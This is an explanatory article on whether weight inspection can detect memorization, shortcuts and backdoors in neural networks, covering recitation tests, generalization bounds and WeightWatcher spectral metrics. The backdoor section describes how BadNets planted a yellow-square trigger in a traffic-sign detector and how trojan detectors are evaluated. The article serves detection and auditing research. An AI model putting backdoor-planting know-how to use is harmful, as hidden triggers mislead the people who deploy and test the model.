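# Detecting memorization, shortcuts and backdoors from a neural network's weights

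## What weight inspection looks for, and what it is given

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Developers usually test the trained network by giving it inputs that were not in the training data and counting the correct answers. Weight inspection tries to determine what the network has learned by examining its parameters. It mainly looks for faults that output tests can miss, such as stored training examples, reliance on cues that merely accompany the right answer, and hidden triggers.

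Meta's Llama 3 language models show that a model can pass an output test and still have a fault. Meta gave the models the openings of passages from their training data and counted how often they continued word for word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a rate of 0.60% for the 70-billion-parameter model on short English passages and describes memorization across the family as low. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, which is consistent with Meta's low average. But the same model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also generated a near-exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, when given the opening "Mr. and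 Mrs. D" and supplied with chapter headings along the way.

Cooper and colleagues also worked from outputs, and they found the memorization because they knew which books to try. But text that a model can reproduce at such length must be encoded in its parameters, since it has nowhere else to be stored, so weight inspection may be able to detect it.

### Three measures of memorization

A model memorizes a training example when it stores that particular example, so that its behaviour on the example depends on having been trained on it. Researchers measure memorization in three ways, which can give different results.

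Memorization in language models is usually tested by recitation, which means reproducing a training passage verbatim when given its opening. The tester splits a passage into a prefix and a suffix, enters the prefix, and checks whether the output matches the suffix exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) applied this test to 100,000 sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), using the last 50 tokens of each as the suffix, and found that larger models recited more.

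Cooper and colleagues refined the test by computing the probability of the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. They counted a passage as memorized if that product reached 0.1%. A 50-token suffix reaches this threshold only if its tokens' probabilities average about 87%, so the test is stricter than the 0.1% figure suggests. In a book published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold.

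Recitation scores are lower bounds, because they depend on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Averages also hide the effect of repetition. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 reproduced the true continuation in 1.28% of generations. For another model, Comma, the rate was 0.9% for sequences that occurred once in the training data and 48.5% for those that occurred ten or more times, though the second group had only 26 prompts.

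Image classifiers do not recite their training data, so researchers study memorization by giving some or all of the training images random labels. The rest of the data doesn't predict these labels, so a network can only get them right by storing them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same network twice on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. With true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. With random labels, it also reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give.

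The third measure, the counterfactual memorization score, asks what difference one example made. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write it for example *i* as:

mem(*i*) = Pr(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − Pr(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Suppose that 95% of networks trained with the photograph classify it as "chair", and 2% of those trained without it do. The score is then 0.93. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the two figures might be 99% and 97%, which gives a score of 0.02.

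Computing these scores directly is impractical for large datasets. Estimating every score in a dataset of 50,000 examples with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million in total. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large image collection, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not, so they could reuse the same runs for every image. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the same comparison to text. *TRAP* (2026) reduces the computation by using only two models, trained the same way on a random split of the data. Its estimate is right on average, but noisy for any single pair.

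A model can pass a recitation test on predictable text even when the text's counterfactual score is near zero. For example, it could continue the whole numbers from 1 to 100 without having trained on that particular list. Real passages also contain some predictable text. In one experiment in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a control model that had not trained on the planted passages still predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had memorized.

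The counterfactual score is an average over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure and a dataset rather than a single file of weights. A method that inspects only one such file can at best estimate the score.

### Overfitting is a separate question

Overfitting means fitting the training data in a way that harms performance on new data. Its usual symptom is a large generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, so a perfect fit does not prove overfitting. Classical theory explains good generalization by the simplicity of the class of models that training can reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the class in this experiment was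 not simple, because it could fit the random labels.

Those two networks had the same architecture and the same number of parameters, so the difference between the useful one and the useless one must lie in the values of their weights. It is much less certain that anyone can identify that difference from the weights without the data.

Memorization can also coexist with good generalization, and even help it, so a small generalization gap is not evidence that a model has memorized nothing. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, about 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. They attribute this to many memorized images being rare but genuine cases, which help the model with similar rare cases later. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in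 the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training set. It still classified 68.7% of validation images correctly, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without the noise. Among language models, Llama 3.1 70B is a capable general model that can also recite a novel.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and natural trojans

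A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of what defines the answer. The standard example is a classifier trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so the classifier can score well by recognizing water, but it then fails on a landbird at the seaside. Many papers call such a cue a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses that term for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" only when a model relies on the pattern. Such patterns can exist in the world, as with birds and water, or come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

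What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A network that classifies birds by the water behind them is using a shortcut, but if its task were to classify habitats, it should use the water and ignore the bird. The weights could be identical in both cases. Inspection may reveal that a network relies on the background, but someone who knows the network's purpose has to decide whether that is a fault.

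A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a detector of US traffic signs by adding images of stop signs with a small yellow square, labelled as speed-limit signs, to its training set. The detector then read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

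A natural trojan is a similar weakness that arises from ordinary training, with no attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 natural trojans in 56 downloaded models, where existing scanners found at most 65. It attributes them mainly to the composition of the training data. Shortcuts are one source. For example, if a network has learned to associate cows with grass, an attacker can use grass much as they would use a planted trigger.

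This overlap complicates backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that commissioned backdoor detectors and tested them on thousands of models. In most of the rounds analysed, half or more of the competing teams misjudged 4% to 14% of the clean models. Natural weaknesses may explain some of these false alarms, but the analysis did not establish that the misjudged models had any. Reese and colleagues came to prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent.

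### Levels of access and kinds of answer

Methods called weight analysis differ considerably in what they need. The least demanding need only the weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines the final layer of a classifier, where each class has its own set of weights, and looks for a class whose weights are distributed differently from the rest. The method uses no training or test data.

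Other methods need both the weights and suitable reference models to compare them with. The detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) subtracts a reference model's parameters from those of the model under test and classifies the result as clean or poisoned. It runs no inputs through the model under test. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis did best on smaller models when sets of reference models were available, and weakened on large ones.

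The most demanding level requires both weights and data. Merullo and colleagues separate the directions in the weights used for recitation from those used for general skills, with a method they also apply to the language model OLMo-2. To find these directions, they pass about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, detect both shortcuts and memorized examples from neuron activity on unlabelled inputs, which requires less data preparation. An auditor who has only the weights cannot run either method.

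The methods also differ in what they return. Some give a score for the whole model, such as the probability that it contains a backdoor. Others give a verdict on one record, such as whether a certain medical file was in the training data. A few name a cue, such as a yellow square or a watery background. A whole-model score can justify rejecting a model, but it doesn't show whether the model memorized a particular book, such as Orwell's *1984*. A named cue has a practical advantage over both because a tester can add it to an input and see how the model responds.

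### Norms and stable rank

Most of a network's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In a basic layer, the network multiplies a list of input values by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. Much of weight inspection consists of summarizing these matrices in a few numbers.

A four-by-four matrix with 3, 1, 1 and 1 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere triples the first input value and leaves the other three unchanged. These stretching factors, 3, 1, 1 and 1, are its singular values. Every matrix has singular values, but the directions it stretches are usually mixtures of the inputs, and an algorithm has to find them.

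The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3, and is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which here is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √12, or about 3.46. It also equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, here 12/9, or about 1.33. It measures how many directions matter. The matrix acts on four directions, but one dominates. The stable rank would be 4 if the four singular values were equal, and 1.03 if they were 10, 1, 1 and 1. Doubling every entry doubles both norms and leaves the stable rank unchanged. None of these quantities involves a training example or a cue, and a dominant direction might carry a useful feature or a harmful one.

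### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors return a score, and the user chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) trained simple classifiers on the final-layer weights of clean and backdoored models that answer questions about images. The mean AUCs were 0.6 or less, little better than chance.

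A detector with an AUC of 0.6 can still be useful. If it recognizes a fifth of the positive cases with certainty and guesses on the rest, its AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A second detector that gives positive cases slightly higher scores on average, with both groups' scores following bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUC. But if only one negative case in a thousand may raise a false alarm, the first detector catches 20% of the positives and the second about 0.3%. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate (the share of positive cases caught) at a fixed, low false positive rate (the share of negative cases wrongly flagged).

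Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common backdoors are. About half of the 19,264 models that Reese and colleagues list in the programme's test collections contained backdoors. The share is presumably far smaller among models in ordinary circulation. If it were one in a hundred, a detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag eight models with backdoors and about fifty without for every thousand it tested.

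## Weight norms and the generalization bounds built on them

Norms are cheap to compute from a file of weights, and statistical learning theory offers a reason to compute them. Its generalization bounds are inequalities that limit how badly a network can do on new data, and many of them depend on the size of the weights. If such a bound were tight, an auditor could use it to judge overfitting without a test set. The general form is:

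error on new data ≤ error on training data + penalty

The inequality assumes that new data come from the same source as the training examples, and it holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%, over the random draw of those examples. The penalty grows with some measure of the network's complexity and usually shrinks as the training set grows. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it rules nothing out, such as a bound of 300% on a classifier's error rate.

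Small weights seemed likely to mean little memorization because they limit how sharply a network's output can change with its input. A network that stores arbitrary labels must often give very different outputs for similar inputs. If two photographs are 0.1 apart and have opposite random labels, so that their outputs must differ by 1, the network's function needs a slope of at least 10 between them. In a plain network with ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the slope cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms.

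A useful penalty also has to depend on the trained weights. A penalty based only on architecture and training set size would be the same for both networks in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It would have to be at least 90 percentage points to cover the network trained on random labels, which makes it useless for the network that generalized well. Restraining the weights during training did not prevent memorization. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of random labels. It still fitted 91.2% when trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

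### The spectrally normalized margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived a penalty from the trained weights and the network's margins. The margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. If a network gives a cat photograph 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", its next-best guess, the margin is 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with constant factors and some logarithmic terms omitted, the bound for every threshold γ above zero is:

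error on new data ≤ *m*(γ) + ‖*X*‖ × *R* × ln(*W*) / (γ × *n*) + √(ln(1/δ) / *n*)

- *m*(γ) is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. A higher threshold raises this term and lowers the next one.
- *n* is the number of training examples.
- ‖*X*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs.
- *W* is the width of the widest layer, counting the input.
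- *R* is the spectral complexity, the only term that measures the trained weights themselves.

For a ReLU network with *L* layers, the spectral complexity is:

*R* = (*s*₁ × … × *s*_L) × [(*b*₁/*s*₁)^(2/3) + … + (*b*_L/*s*_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

Here *s*ᵢ is the spectral norm of layer *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of its weight matrix after subtracting a reference matrix chosen in advance, which may be all zeros. For example, the four-by-four diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1, 1 and 1 has *s* = 3 and, with a zero reference, *b* = 6. A network with one such layer has *R* = 6. With two layers *R* is about 51, and with ten it is about 3.7 million. Most of that growth comes from multiplying the spectral norms, which is why bounds of this kind become enormous for deep networks.

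An auditor with only the weights can compute *R* but not the bound, which also depends on ‖*X*‖ and the margins. Computing ‖*X*‖ requires the training inputs, and computing the margins requires both the inputs and their labels.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalization gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for the two sets of labels and separated clearly only after they were divided by *R* and the scale of the data. Combining the margins with *R* therefore did reveal memorization, at least between two networks with the same architecture and training procedure.

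### Rescaling the weights without changing the network

Suppose a network has two weight matrices, *A* and *B*, with a ReLU between them. Multiplying *A* and its layer's biases by 10 and dividing *B* by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This is because ReLU(10*z*) = 10 × ReLU(*z*), so the smaller *B* cancels the factor of 10.

If *A* and *B* are both the four-by-four matrix above, each has a squared Frobenius norm of 12. The change raises the sum of squared norms from 24 to 1,200 + 0.12 = 1,200.12 but leaves the product of spectral norms at 9 (3 × 3 before, 30 × 0.3 after). With zero reference matrices, *R* also stays the same, because each *b*ᵢ scales by the same factor as its *s*ᵢ. Rescaling can therefore increase the sum of squared norms fiftyfold without altering anything the network has memorized, so a fixed alarm threshold on that sum would be meaningless.

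The product of spectral norms has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying only *B* by 10 makes every output ten times larger and raises the product from 9 to 90, but the predicted classes stay the same. The margins also grow tenfold, so *R*/γ is unchanged. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound needs this normalization to be valid, since otherwise rescaling could make the margins, and hence the guarantee, arbitrarily favourable. Only the ratio is informative, and computing it requires data.

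Ordinary training can cause similar changes of scale. Zhang and Louis (2025) prove in *Position* that when normalization layers cancel the scale of a network's weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step even though the weight norms grow by orders of magnitude under one of them.

### How well norms rank trained networks

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it ranked networks in the right order. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where the model with the larger norm had the lower test error, using linear models fitted exactly to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The smallest-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error halved. However, the transform changed the inputs as well as the weights, so this was not a controlled comparison.

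In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test of more than 40 measures. Their main analysis used 2,187 image classifiers, one for every combination of three values of seven training settings, such as depth, learning rate and dropout. They trained the networks to about the same training loss on CIFAR10 and scored how well each measure ranked them by generalization gap. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, it can be converted into the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order.

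| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | 23% |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 74% |
| True gap with a little noise added | 0.71 | 86% |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up these products over all paths. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error, so computing it requires training data.

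The spectral measure, similar to the one in Bartlett and colleagues' bound, predicted the generalization gap worse than guessing, because networks with higher spectral complexity tended to have smaller gaps. Dropout probably explains part of this, since networks trained with more dropout tended to have larger norms and smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the largest singular values may not capture a network's capacity. Other researchers use more of the spectrum, for example by fitting power-law exponents to it.

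An average over thousands of networks can hide consistent failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, using CIFAR10 and a set of house-number photographs. They made 1.6 million such comparisons with 24 measures. For every measure, they found at least one change of setting where it wrongly predicted the direction of the change in generalization in all the repeated runs. Most measures did follow changes in training set size, and norm-based ones did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. But an auditor may not know which settings a model's developer used, and so may be unable to tell whether the norm is reliable for that model.

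Zhang and Louis found that the path norm, one of the better performers in Jiang and colleagues' study, is also unstable. They trained a ResNet-50 network on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimizer, the path norm was around 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With another optimizer, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down, though the test error barely differed between the two. They also corrupted a growing share of the labels, which forces a network to memorize more. Changing Adam's learning rate tenfold reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as the share of corrupted labels grew.

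Some researchers think a measure should be sensitive to the optimizer, since the optimizer influences which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change when the function changes, but they object to measures that vary widely while predictions and test error stay almost fixed. That objection seems decisive for weight inspection. The PAC-Bayes bound they favour applies to functions instead of weights and follows the difficulty of the data, but it does not use the trained weights, so it cannot distinguish one set of them from another.

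### Bounds that grow with more training data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds based on weight norms can grow with more training data, although they should shrink as the error does. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to *m*^−0.43, where *m* is the number of training examples. The penalty from Bartlett and colleagues, and a related one, grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell to about 37% of its former value while the bounds became at least 4.8 times as large. This was mainly because the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to *m*. The bounds scaled better with *m* when the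 networks updated their weights on larger batches of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence, the usual method of deriving bounds, can fail completely. It requires training error and true error to be close for all the networks that training might produce, on nearly all the datasets it might receive. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few informative numbers and a great many random ones. Training gives it one set of weights that identifies the class and another that is the sum of the training examples' random parts, each added or subtracted according to its class. On new data the random parts almost cancel, so the true error is tiny. But if the sign of every random part in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every example wrong. That altered dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the real one, so the method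 has to allow for a gap of almost 100% between the two errors.

In this example, the second set of weights is a literal record of the training examples but barely lowers average accuracy, so even a perfect estimate of the generalization gap would not reveal the memorization.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Norm-based bounds have remained vacuous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a recent one for two ordinary image classifiers. The bound was about 314 million percent for the MNIST network, which had a test error of 0.50%, and 3.8 × 10²¹ percent for the CIFAR10 network, which had a test error of 5.84%.

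Much tighter guarantees come from PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a random collection of networks, typically made by adding noise to the trained weights. Its penalty depends on how far the distribution of these networks is from one chosen before training. If the training error stays low under considerable noise, training did not have to set the weights very precisely, and the penalty is small. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a small network with random weights on MNIST.

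A compression bound depends on the size of the compressed model file. A model that fits its training data and compresses to a few bits cannot store many arbitrary labels. For a classifier that compresses to *k* bits and has *n* training examples, the main part of the penalty added to its training error is √(*k* × ln 2 / 2*n*). With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the penalty is about 21 percentage points for a model of one kilobyte (8,000 bits) and about 680 points for a model of one megabyte, so the bound is useful only for severely compressed models.

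Bazinet and colleagues bound a model's error without compressing the model. They train a simpler surrogate with a good bound of its own, then count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data kept out of training. The original model's error is at most the surrogate's bound plus an upper limit on the disagreement. Their tightest bounds were 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR10. These guarantees are valid, but the calculation uses only the original model's predictions, not its weights. The surrogate behind the best figures also got its own bound from a test on held-out examples, so these results depend little on inspecting weights.

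A bound can also be tight for an unhelpful reason. Zhang and Louis analyzed an earlier compression bound for image classifiers and found that most of its value was the error that compression introduced. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of training data.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, the bounds usually limit the average loss on the next token. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds, meaning better than guessing uniformly among all tokens, for models up to LLaMA2-70B. Earlier bounds counted each document as one data point and worked only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in their dataset and reduced each weight to between two and four bits. Their guarantee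 covers only new continuations of contexts that occurred in training.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a typical calculation for a model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, stored at three bits per parameter. The training loss is around 2 nats per token, which means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. The bound allows a loss up to 1.8 nats higher, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%, so the guarantee is much better than guessing but still far from the model's measured performance. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports similarly loose bounds for two small models. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, the measured loss is 7.37 and guessing gives 15.62. For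 Gemma-2B, the three figures are 13.60, 6.43 and 17.97.

The complexity term in Finzi and colleagues' bound depends almost entirely on the number of parameters per training token and the number of bits per parameter. Two models of the same size, precision and training length therefore get nearly the same value, even if only one of them can recite a novel. The bound's other terms are averages over the training tokens, so a single book barely affects them.

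*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out that these language-model bounds also apply to the compressed copy and may not hold for the original. This is a serious gap for memorization, because Lotfi and colleagues found that compressing a model removed memorized facts faster than it reduced the model's ability to recognize patterns. A certificate could therefore cover a copy that lacks some of what the released model still stores.

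### Why a tight bound would still miss the fault

No current bound is tight enough to flag a single model from its weights. A bound is also only an upper limit, so it can certify that a model's average error is low but not that it is high. The CIFAR10 network with a bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent, for example, was right about 94% of the time. Average error is easier to measure on held-out data. With 10,000 examples, a standard inequality guarantees with 99% confidence that the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one.

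Even an exact average error would not identify a stored record. In a training set of 50,000 examples, one example changes the average by at most 0.002 percentage points. The margin bound uses the number of training examples that fall below the threshold, regardless of which ones they are. Two models can therefore have identical bounds even if only one of them has stored a patient's file.

The bounds miss shortcuts for a different reason, because the guarantee covers new data from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut still works. A bird classifier that relies only on the background has low error on such data because images that break the pattern are too rare to affect the average, and a tight bound would correctly reflect this. A backdoor trigger is even rarer in ordinary inputs, so the backdoored traffic-sign detector could have a valid guarantee almost as good as a clean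 detector's.

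## Reading overfitting from the spectrum of weight matrices

A norm reduces a weight matrix's singular values to a single number. Heavy-tailed self-regularization, a theory by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, uses their distribution instead. According to the theory, training gives a layer a characteristic pattern of large singular values, and this pattern shows whether the layer has learned too little, enough or too much. Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher measures the pattern from the weights alone. If the theory is right, an auditor could use it to detect overfitting in a downloaded model whose training data are secret.

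### How WeightWatcher calculates α

WeightWatcher analyses each weight matrix *W* separately:

1. It forms the correlation matrix *X* = *W*ᵀ*W* / *N*, where *N* is the number of rows and *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped.
2. It calculates the eigenvalues of *X*, which are the squared singular values of *W* divided by *N*.
3. It chooses a starting point, λ_min, and treats the eigenvalues from there upwards as the tail.
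4. It fits a power law to the tail, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α), and reports the exponent α.

The exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. If α is 4, an eighth of the tail eigenvalues above a given size also exceed twice that size. If α is 2, half do, and if α is 1.1, 93% do. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few directions are far stronger than the rest.

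Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, consider a layer healthy if its α is between 2 and about 5 or 6, and ideally 2. They consider a layer overfitted if its α is below 2. A layer with α above the healthy range is close to random and has learned little. The upper limit is loose and depends partly on the shape of the matrix. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), which tests spectral metrics against membership inference, sets the upper limit at 4.

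The theoretical case for α = 2 rests on how much eigenvalues of different sizes add to the total. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) considers successive bands of eigenvalues, such as those from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8. At α = 2, every band adds the same amount. At α = 3, each band adds half as much as the one before. At α = 1.5, each adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the few largest eigenvalues dominate. Martin compares this to estimating an average from data with extreme values, where two samples can give very different answers, and proposes that a layer in this state depends too heavily on its particular training sample.

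This explains why 2 is a natural boundary for power laws, but it doesn't prove that a layer with an α below 2 has memorized anything. Martin describes the link between α ≈ 2 and good generalization as an empirical finding. An early survey by Martin and Mahoney, *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), covered nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 pretrained networks. α was between 2 and 4 in 70% to 80% of them, and below 2 in 10% to 20%. A low α in one layer is weak evidence of a fault, since many published networks have such layers.

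The estimate also depends on where the tail starts. For a tail of *n* eigenvalues, the standard formula is:

α = 1 + *n* / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₙ/λ_min)]

If the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, α is 1.96. Starting the tail at 2 raises α to 2.44, and starting it at 4 raises α to 3.89. Real layers usually have many more eigenvalues, which makes the estimate steadier, but Prakash and Martin warn that it remains very sensitive to the starting point. WeightWatcher automatically chooses the starting point that gives the closest fit, which reduces the scope for error and makes the result reproducible. However, it can still return an α for a spectrum that doesn't follow a power law.

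### Correlation traps

WeightWatcher can also search for what Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, in *SETOL* (2025), call correlation traps. It shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any learned arrangement but keeps the numbers themselves. It then compares the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes large matrices of independent random numbers without extreme values. For a matrix with *N* rows, *M* columns and entries of variance σ², the law puts the eigenvalues between these two edges:

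σ² × (1 − √(*M*/*N*))² and σ² × (1 + √(*M*/*N*))²

For a 1,000 by 250 matrix with unit variance, √(*M*/*N*) is 0.5, so the eigenvalues should lie between 0.25 and 2.25. WeightWatcher adds a small margin to the upper limit to allow for random fluctuations, and counts every eigenvalue above the adjusted limit as a trap.

Suppose one entry of this matrix is 100. Wherever the shuffle puts it, the squared length of its column divided by *N* is at least 100²/1,000 = 10, and the largest eigenvalue cannot be smaller than that. With the column's other entries included, the spectrum gains an eigenvalue of about 11, far beyond the edge. By the same calculation, any entry above about 47 guarantees an eigenvalue beyond 2.25.

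Despite their name, correlation traps come from the values of the entries rather than from correlations between weights, which the shuffle removes. The cause is usually outliers, but an offset shared by all entries can have the same effect. For example, adding 0.1 to every entry of a zero-mean matrix with the dimensions above would raise its largest eigenvalue to nearly 4.

Memorization is only one possible cause of outlier weights. Martin notes that traps often appear with aggressive learning rates or prolonged training. Prakash and Martin also cite research suggesting that ordinary gradient descent can drive a few weights to extreme values. Whether traps indicate overfitting therefore has to be tested empirically.

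### Grokking and the later collapse

The main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new data for a long time, until its test accuracy suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin trained two small networks far beyond this point. One was a three-layer network that learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images, and the other was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113.

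The digit network had fitted its training images by about 100,000 steps and reached its best test accuracy at about a million. By ten million steps, its test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, although its training accuracy remained almost perfect. The addition network's test accuracy averaged 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards, with perfect training accuracy throughout. Prakash and Martin call the last phase anti-grokking. Their description of it as a collapse to chance overstates the decline, since guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the additions.

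| Measure | Before grokking | Grokking | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α, digits | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Average α, addition | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Traps in the first layer, digits | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps per matrix, addition | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

The digit network's α moved in the predicted direction, but when the network generalized best, α averaged 2.9 across the two hidden layers (3.6 and 2.3), not the predicted 2. A repeat with smaller initial weights gave an average of 2.7. α reached 2 only later, when traps had appeared and test accuracy was already falling, so a developer who stopped training at α = 2 would have stopped too late. Prakash and Martin attribute the delay to the small training set. A run with weight decay fits the theory better, because α stayed near 2 while test accuracy stayed near its peak.

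The figures from before grokking are a bigger problem for weight inspection, because an auditor would have found no sign of overfitting in them. At that stage, both networks had memorized their training data and performed much worse on new data. Yet neither had any traps, and an average α of about 4 is within Prakash and Martin's healthy range. They do note an α of 5.0 in the digit network's first layer, which they interpret as undertrained.

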